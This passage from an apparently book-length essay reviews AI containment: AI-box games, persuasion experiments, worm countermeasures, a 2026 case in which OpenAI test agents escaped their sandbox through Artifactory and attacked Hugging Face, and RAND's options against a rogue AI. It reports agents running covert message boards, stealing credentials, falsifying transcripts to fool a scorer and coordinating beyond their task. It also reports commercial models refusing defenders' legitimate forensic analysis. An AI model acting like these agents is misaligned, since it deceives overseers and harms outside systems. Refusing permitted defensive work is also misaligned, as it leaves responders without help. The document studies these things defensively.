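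- The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. A trick that gets the gatekeeper to type the words by accident doesn't count.
- The AI player can promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything in real life.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one and it works.
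- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002 and the second, with $20 at stake, in July. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

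Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are surprising if you expect that a determined person can keep saying no for two hours, but five games are too few to tell us much. Even if he had picked his opponents at random, the results would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. He relaxed this for the high-stakes games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him more curious than convinced. The one who let him out later said they hadn't cared about the money when they started and were interested in his methods. That gatekeeper doubted that he could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

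Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he didn't want people to read one, decide that they would never have fallen for it, and go on believing that they were safe. But without the transcripts, nobody else can check whether the gatekeeper was really trying, or learn which safeguards would have helped. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The best-documented later player goes by Tuxedage. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes one win as the gatekeeper and another as the AI. So many people asked for a game afterward that Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders, who paid $300 each and would have owed another $750 if they lost. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reports losing both of these games as the AI, after predicting a 90% chance of winning one and an 85% chance of winning the other. That brought Tuxedage's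 record to three wins and three losses.

Both gatekeepers had been almost certain they would win, and both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. One of them, Alexei, concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely you are to be persuaded. That seems right, and people make much the same mistake when they assume a countermeasure is safe because its author can't think of a way around it.

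These two games also suggest that preparation helps. Alexei had negotiated a rule change that let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imaginary world, so the AI player could not invent convenient ones. The other gatekeeper had studied what Tuxedage had published about earlier games and recognized some of the approach in time. Similarly, in Go, defending against a known attack took fairly little effort.

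Other people have played too, and some gatekeepers have lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such game. But nobody knows how many games have gone unreported. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to report, so escapes may well be overrepresented in the published games.

If the person playing the AI can talk the gatekeeper into opening the box, a superintelligence presumably could too, at least with the same gatekeeper. A loss for the AI player is weaker evidence, because a superintelligence might still succeed where a person failed.

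However, giving in is easier in the game than it would be in the real job. Gatekeepers who give in lose a little money and pride, and no dangerous AI gets out. A real gatekeeper could also walk away, ask a colleague or follow a rule that nobody may release the AI alone, but the game forbids all of these. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to play it. On the other hand, a real AI could tempt the gatekeeper with things that a human player can't offer, such as a working cure for a disease.

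### How well real AIs change minds

Much better evidence on persuasion came in 2026 from experiments with real AIs, control groups and thousands of participants. No participant had to guard an AI, but the experiments avoid most of the problems of the AI-box games.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved people, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how many points further the AI moved them.

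| Human persuaders | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was, whether an ordinary participant, a tournament winner or a debater, and no one's estimate was higher than the AI's average.

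In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words at a time and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

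Keepers could easily copy this limit without knowing what the AI is planning. As in the Jerusalem chess tournament, slowing the contest down helped the weaker side. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A superintelligence would probably make better use of 50 words than they did.

Keepers also shouldn't expect to notice when an AI is misleading them. Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

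It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a keeper, because most people have no duty to keep their opinion on a policy and nothing bad happens to them if they change it. Even so, only 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed with the AI ended up supporting it. If releasing an AI required three people to agree, and the AI persuaded each of them independently at that rate, it would persuade all three about 11% of the time. Real keepers would have much stronger reasons to resist, but they would also work together and share assumptions, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

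Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about confining an AI, which needs to persuade its keeper only long enough to be let out.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

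Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the effect was just detectable. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

The main reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. The rest saw only brief remarks, and seeing more of them didn't seem to help. The people the chatbot was supposed to persuade were also slightly more likely than the control group to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

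This suggests that what keepers discuss with a boxed AI matters. If they ask it only about protein chemistry, it will have few openings to argue for its release, and an attempt to change the subject should look strange. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. The keepers' employer could have people who never talk to the AI read the transcripts.

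The chatbot was following a deliberately cautious instruction, though, and raised the subject at most once in a conversation. It wasn't trying to get anything for itself. An AI that wanted to get out could study its keeper for months and wait to push until the keeper was tired or angry with the company. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but a keeper would be at least as aware that the AI might try to persuade them.

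Most of these protections apply only while the AI is confined. On the open internet, it could write without limits on volume or speed and choose whom to talk to, so it wouldn't need to persuade any particular person. If only one person in a thousand agreed to help, a million conversations would yield a thousand helpers.

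## Case reports of countermeasures against worms and AI agents

For more than fifty years, programmers have been writing countermeasures against programs loose on real networks. Until recently most of the targets were worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another and do much the same thing on each. In July 2026 the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face had to defend itself against hundreds of AI agents, which tried something else whenever a defence blocked them.

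### Reaper, Welchia and WannaCry

In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It only displayed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper to move across the network and delete the copies.

Reaper worked because Creeper could not hide and moved by a route that any other program could take, on a network of a few dozen computers. Tomlinson had also written the version of Creeper that Reaper hunted, an advantage few people who write countermeasures have. Reaper is a distant precursor of the hunter-killer AI that some researchers have proposed against a rogue AI.

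In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and made many computers restart repeatedly. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many people had not installed it. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia entered through the same flaw, stopped Blaster and deleted its file. It then downloaded Microsoft's patch, which prevented both worms from using the flaw.

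Welchia cleaned up many machines, but it clogged networks by sending signals to huge numbers of internet addresses in search of more. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. The computers' owners had not agreed to any of this, and the author could not recall the worm.

Blaster never reacted to Welchia, but people soon released altered versions of Blaster, one of which used the file name teekids.exe instead of msblast.exe. Welchia searched for the old name, so it missed the renamed file. Renaming the file did not help the worm infect computers that already had Microsoft's patch, because every version of Blaster exploited the same vulnerability.

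WannaCry, which began spreading on 12 May 2017, is the closest of these cases to a film ending. It encrypted files and demanded money to unlock them, and it hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, saw that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it for about $10, hoping to track infections. The worm turned out to be programmed to stop if the address responded, so new infections stopped doing harm almost everywhere.

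The most likely explanation is that the worm's developers wanted to stop researchers from studying it. Researchers often run a suspicious program on a simulated internet that answers every request, so a reply from an address that doesn't exist suggests that the program is being studied. Once Hutchins registered the address, the worm got a reply on the real internet too, just as it would have in a laboratory.

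A more capable program would have had other ways to tell the difference, but WannaCry had only this test and could not replace it without the attackers or someone else with a copy changing the code. Within days, new versions appeared with a different address, which other researchers registered, and one appeared with no working switch. Hutchins's address also did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted, or protect computers that could not reach it.

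Each of these countermeasures exploited something fixed in its target. The targets changed only when people rewrote them, which usually took days, so the defenders could work at a human pace too.

### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, meaning that they could run commands on a computer and keep working towards a goal. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure their full capabilities.

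The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran as an intermediary. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May. One agent was missing a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them.

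Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model has solved, and some of these probably have no solution. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board were among these 198. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work, and it let some of them work far longer than its customers can.

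### A repair that lasted two days

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this at the time. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded and crashed Artifactory, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it.

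OpenAI then took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system, blocked the routes the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw. The rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day.

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory. The repair had held for less than 47 hours, and the tests were not running for about half of that time.

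By the afternoon the agents also had a new message board, with their notes written in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI had trained the model that did this during the weeks when the old board and the old internet route were open. Rebuilding Artifactory removed the notes, but not whatever the model had learned in training about using Artifactory this way.

A similar repair would probably have been enough against Blaster, which had only one way in and could not look for another. OpenAI had closed particular routes but left Artifactory connected to both the agents and the internet, so the agents could search for another route at machine speed.

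### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to reveal private information. That afternoon an agent got the servers to run its commands. From there, OpenAI says, the agents gained administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines in less than 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers.

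In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Hugging Face's summary of the evidence, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. He compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out of control. The daily totals below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the same evidence by the IT company noze.

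| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base on an outside machine |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways into Hugging Face |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering its production systems and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and trying to keep access |

On 11 July, this comes to one action every 11 seconds, all day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder who failed that often would be slow and might give up, but the agents could try again almost immediately after each failure.

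### How Hugging Face got them out

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the important alerts from its security systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this model-based system with discovering the attack, but the discovery was slow. noze explains that several of the company's security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but nobody had given them a high enough priority or connected them. The two busiest days also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

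On Monday 13 July the security team cut off the agents' network access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, nearly 58 hours after Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private information.

Hugging Face also closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, cancelled and replaced the credentials they had taken, and began replacing many others as a precaution. These steps are standard after any break-in. An attacker whose stolen credentials still work can return even after the defenders have removed its tools.

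The largest job was rebuilding machines. Hugging Face reinstalled about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from their test across the company's servers, and much of it closely resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team struggled to tell the test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt any system it was unsure about.

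Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus, but people who wipe a machine don't have to decide which of its programs are harmful. They only need a clean copy to restore and the right to wipe the machine. Hugging Face had both, but someone trying to remove an AI that has spread across other people's computers might have neither.

Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had been using as a base. The logs gave investigators much of the evidence for what had happened. Recovering them was about as close as the defence came to a counterattack, as nobody used a program to attack the agents.

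### When the defenders' AI refused to help

No person could read 17,600 actions quickly, so Hugging Face wanted AI to reconstruct what the agents had done. It first sent large amounts of real attack code to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

The safeguards could not reliably distinguish investigators from attackers, because an investigator has to ask what malicious code does and how it works, and an attacker would ask the same questions. This did not hinder the attacking agents, because OpenAI had turned off their safeguards for the test.

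The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so neither the attack code nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

GLM-5.2 also helped to decode messages the agents had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, and the investigators found the rest only after working out how to reverse the scrambling. This was easier because the agents had left many of their encryption keys behind.

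Hugging Face got good help from a weaker model, but the stronger ones were unavailable when it needed them. This complicates the suggestion that people could always fight a powerful AI with help from the next best one. Many of the nearly 700 security chiefs who met ten days after the attack ended drew the same practical lesson. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry body that organised the meeting, advised companies to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one.

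It also advised rebuilding from clean copies instead of trying to reconstruct every step an AI had taken, since AI-driven attacks leave so much meaningless material behind. It recommended scattering fake credentials around a company's systems as well, according to Red Sky Alliance. Current models have trouble telling these from real ones, so an agent that tries one wastes time and reveals itself.

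Fake credentials are an old idea, but of the measures in this case they are the most like the traps in films. They would work only as long as they continue to deceive models, whereas cutting off the network does not depend on deception.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

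OpenAI's first useful alert came on 19 July, six days after the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face. By then, agents in OpenAI's research systems were attacking OpenAI itself. Some came from a different unreleased model. They had found secret keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. This shows why Hugging Face replaced so many credentials. Any later agent could use stolen keys to continue the attack, even if the agents that stole them were no longer running.

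While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this is how OpenAI realised that the attack had come from its own agents.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They stopped the ExploitGym tests, cut off nearly all outside connections and later removed Artifactory from that part of the research system. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every run of the model family responsible, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

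OpenAI took more than a week to find this last version, even though it owned the computers, knew what it was looking for and faced no resistance. That delay should worry anyone relying on an off switch. The switch worked each time, but people had to know there was something to switch off, as Wiener warned in 1960.

OpenAI now uses another AI to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so it is not surprising that the new version would have caught it. The alert on 27 June also reached people, and they let the test continue.

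### What METR's investigators learned about the agents

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study why its agents had behaved this way. They spent six days at OpenAI and had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

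OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But the investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% participated. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought the results would be useful and because they tended to help other agents.

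The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, although early reports suggested they were after the answers. Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not found the flag in the intended way, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

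One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave out hundreds of assignments. On 9 July it gave out nearly a fifth of all the assignments on the board, but by 11 July its share had fallen to about a twentieth. The agents agreed on words for reserving a job or telling others to stop, and they maintained shared tools. They also duplicated one another's work and sometimes clashed.

Some agents took risks that could benefit only the group. Testing a trick could require an agent to break the program it was supposed to attack, which would almost certainly make it fail its own task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had nearly run out of time and pressed them to volunteer. Several ended their own runs this way while sending useful information back to the board.

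The agents also tried to falsify their records. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear signs of this. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, although larger ones would have been harder to spot. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw none trying to fool people.

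OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' report that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The disagreement matters because almost everything people know about the agents' motives comes from such records. It is somewhat reassuring that the agents seem not to have tried to falsify their written reasoning.

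The investigators also could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although they say it removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It missed some of the falsified commands.

### Anthropic's incidents

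Some of Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed the four intrusions by Claude models that it had found by searching old transcripts. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

The misconfigured tests had left Claude connected to the internet, so it did not have to break out of anything, unlike in the OpenAI case. Anthropic concluded that the models gave too little weight to signs that the systems around them were real, and it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

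Anthropic found the intrusions in old records after they had ended, so these cases are better evidence about detection than about whether people can remove an AI that has broken in. OpenAI's agents were much more conspicuous, but their victim was still the first to notice them.

### Why ordinary security work was enough

Hugging Face used existing measures to remove hundreds of capable, adaptive agents. It shut off their access, replaced the credentials and wiped the machines. This would have worked on agents with almost any plan, because every plan that involved Hugging Face's servers required access to them. OpenAI's repair in early July depended much more on knowing which methods the agents would use.

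But the agents were not vastly more capable than the people they were up against. They were much faster and far outnumbered any company's security staff. They were also careless. Red Sky Alliance describes them repeating steps that had already worked, following sophisticated attacks with pointless commands, and filling logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes Hugging Face's view that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, though more slowly.

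The models tried to keep their access to Hugging Face's servers to learn about the test, not to survive. They ran on OpenAI's computers and sent commands and small programs to Hugging Face from there. The intrusion ended when those programs lost their connection. A rogue AI that had copied itself onto the servers could have kept running there, and might have sent more copies elsewhere before anyone noticed it.

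Hugging Face was also lucky in some respects. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack that they had identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access. The researchers don't know why the agents stopped. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them with the scorer. So the attack had already lost much of its strength when the security team shut it out.

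The delay in removing the agents would have been much more harmful if they had been trying to do damage. They had administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems for more than a day before the team removed them, and an agent with that much control can delete data in minutes. The agents' restraint protected Hugging Face's data as much as the company's defences did. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that whenever the agents gave the cloud service a destructive command, they asked it only to simulate the result.

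The security chiefs seem about right to conclude, in the Cloud Security Alliance's summary, that ordinary controls remain necessary but are not sufficient against a system that will try any available path to its goal. Gadi Evron, who led the work, wants to put controls inside the agents to watch their decisions. A company can install these in agents it runs, but Hugging Face could not have, because the agents belonged to someone else.

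### Ajeya Cotra's warning and the replies to it

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the incident was far more serious than most people realise. Six months earlier, researchers had seen cheating in which a single agent might edit a test so that its program would pass. Writing for herself and not for METR, Cotra said that going from that to a thousand agents cooperating for days covered more than half the distance to a full AI takeover.

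Cotra expects the danger to begin inside an AI company. If agents' ambition and deceptiveness increase by as much again, they may try to keep a hidden operation running on the company's computers. In late August 2026, she wrote that the leading models would probably be able to do this within six months. The hidden agents could then interfere with the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models as the company builds them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same models.

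She also points out that the agents made very little effort to hide from people. They focused on an automated scorer, and could easily have put the same work into deceiving investigators. The next group might do that, so she doubts there will be another warning this clear.

One skeptical reader listed ways AI might take over, such as advanced nanotechnology, robots or nuclear weapons, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months referred to the first step, the hidden operation, and not to the takeover. This appears to be the right reading, and Cotra expanded her explanation after people asked about it. A third reader suggested that "rogue" was the wrong word for agents that were simply trying very hard to finish a task, and for which communicating and hiding things had become useful.

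OpenAI presents the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, but some of its own findings count against this. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared things they should not have. This suggests the behaviour had been growing for some time before the conditions in July exposed it. OpenAI also found that agents using its public product's instructions and tools were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same test, so the conditions clearly mattered a lot.

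Nobody can measure whether Cotra's estimate of more than half the distance is right, and the estimate is mostly about what the agents were willing to do. Taking over a company would also require much greater ability than they showed at Hugging Face, where most of what they tried failed. But their clumsiness is likely to change sooner than anything else in this case. If she is right about the hidden operation, it could begin by the end of February 2027, and it would be hard to confirm because nobody would have found it if it were working.

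## Studies of how to stop an AI that has already spread

OpenAI's agents lost their access to Hugging Face when the security team cut their connections, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. Nobody has yet had to remove an AI that has copied itself onto other people's machines around the world. The closest study of that situation is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND.

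Michael Vermeer defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. He assumes that it has spread worldwide or soon will, and that the US government has concluded that a catastrophe is likely and close. He considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks this would often be better if people know where the AI is. It also excludes trying to threaten or persuade the AI.

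He examines three options: detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground, shutting down the internet, and using software to fight the AI. He told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people "throw out these wild options" as if they were viable.

### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. The fast first part of the pulse does the most damage to electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. A bigger bomb hardly raises this peak, because the field levels off at about that strength.

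Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls reduce it to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna, and Vermeer expects large data centres to be among the better-protected buildings. He thinks the only way to find out how much damage a pulse would do is to set one off. A pulse might harm the power grid more than the computers, though that could still deprive the AI of electricity.

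One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its maximum over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one, and a fast AI could respond in the gaps.

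Other nuclear powers might retaliate, because the pulses would look exactly like a first strike. Even if they didn't, the pulses could do more harm to people than to the AI. An AI that survived in shielded machines, or restored itself from backups, would then face opponents without electricity, telephones or computers. Vermeer doubts that pulses are viable.

### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down without one.

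One option is to attack the system that directs traffic between networks. Each network announces which addresses people can reach through it, and if all the largest providers withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these providers, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the country. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the withdrawals.

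He thinks the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many other computers keep copies of the records, so if the root servers were shut down, it might take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could store the numerical addresses and keep working, so the loss of the names would affect people far more than the AI.

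The remaining approach is to disconnect the equipment. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disconnecting them all would take too long to be useful. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some.

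A slow internet connection would considerably delay an AI's spread, but its existing copies could still coordinate, because short messages need very little bandwidth. The largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI. Copying one at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours.

None of these methods removes the AI from computers it has already infected. People would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet, while banks, hospitals and power companies struggled to work without it too.

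### Digital vermin

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that people could release against the AI. One is digital vermin, an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs copy themselves from computer to computer and change their own code to suit each new machine. Geist had in mind digital organisms that escaped from a simulation, but in Vermeer's version people would release them deliberately to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, as an invasive pest uses up the food in an ecosystem. Each copy would keep starting pointless calculations, leaving less of the machine's capacity for the AI.

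The attraction is that the vermin would attack a bottleneck, the AI's supply of computing power, without having to understand what it was doing.

To do that, the vermin would have to get onto machines the AI controls and stay there. Vermeer thinks people would probably have software capable of breaking in, since a rogue AI with the same ability would already exist. But the escaped AI might be the only model with that ability. It could also have repaired the flaws in its machines before the vermin arrived, as Welchia did when it installed Microsoft's patch. Even if the vermin got in, Vermeer is unsure whether they could adapt quickly enough to stop a capable AI from deleting them.

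Ideally, the vermin would contain a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up, and because the AI might find the switch and use it against the vermin.

Evolution could also make the switch unreliable. If the vermin change as they spread, a few copies may lose the switch, and those copies will survive when somebody uses it. Natural selection also might not favour vermin that compete with the AI. A copy on a poorly protected hospital computer gets as much processing time as one on a machine the AI controls, and is much less likely to meet an opponent trying to delete it. The vermin could therefore spread through people's computers without removing the AI.

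### Hunter-killer AI

A hunter-killer AI would search for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it, much as Reaper removed Creeper from the ARPANET. Vermeer says it would need at least three things:

- enough skill at breaking into computers to establish itself on new ones
- the ability to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power
- human control, or goals that match what people want.

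It may be impossible to build a hunter program that is both strong enough to defeat a rogue AI and safe enough to release. The rogue AI can change its methods at any time without approval. If a person must approve the hunter's every step, the AI can move before the approval comes, and if the hunter must stay out of hospital networks, the AI can hide in them. Each restriction people lifted would leave them with less control over a program designed to break into computers. Vermeer suggests that other AIs could supervise the hunter, though they might restrict it so much that it loses.

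Losing control of the hunter could leave people worse off than before. They would face two rogue AIs, and they would have given the second one data centres that the first lacked. They would also have relied on safety methods similar to those that had just failed. This last problem is less serious if a careless company built the first AI and a careful one builds the hunter, but it is hard to be careful in a crisis.

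The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. Vermeer expects the rogue AI to have to break into scattered devices to get it, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. He thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, as the extra queen made up for the amateur's weaker play against Stockfish.

Vermeer acknowledges that the data centres' usefulness depends on how much extra computing power improves the hunter's abilities. It also depends on the rogue AI not having a data centre of its own, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it might be running in one that belongs to a rogue state. More computing power also wouldn't get the hunter onto a machine that is switched off or disconnected, so an infected laptop in a drawer could restart the spread months later.

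### Vermeer's conclusions

Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative. He would combine the three. People might first release a hunter AI, then shut down parts of the internet to limit the rogue AI's movements, and use nuclear pulses only if everything else had failed. He warns that even all three together might not be enough.

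He therefore gives top priority to preventing such a crisis. He also recommends planning with other countries in advance. The options he studied are weak partly because he assumed that the United States would act alone and in a hurry. If governments and companies had already agreed what to do, they could isolate many local systems at once with much less damage.

The paper is one expert's preliminary judgement, and some parts are firmer than others. Anyone can check the number of cables or recalculate the area that a pulse covers, but how well a rogue AI would cope without domain names can't be tested, because no AI of the kind Vermeer describes exists. His ranking may also overrate the AI tools. Engineers know in detail how the internet works, so he can list many reasons why a shutdown would fail. Faults in a hunter-killer AI are harder to find because nobody has designed one.

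### Hunting after the AI is contained

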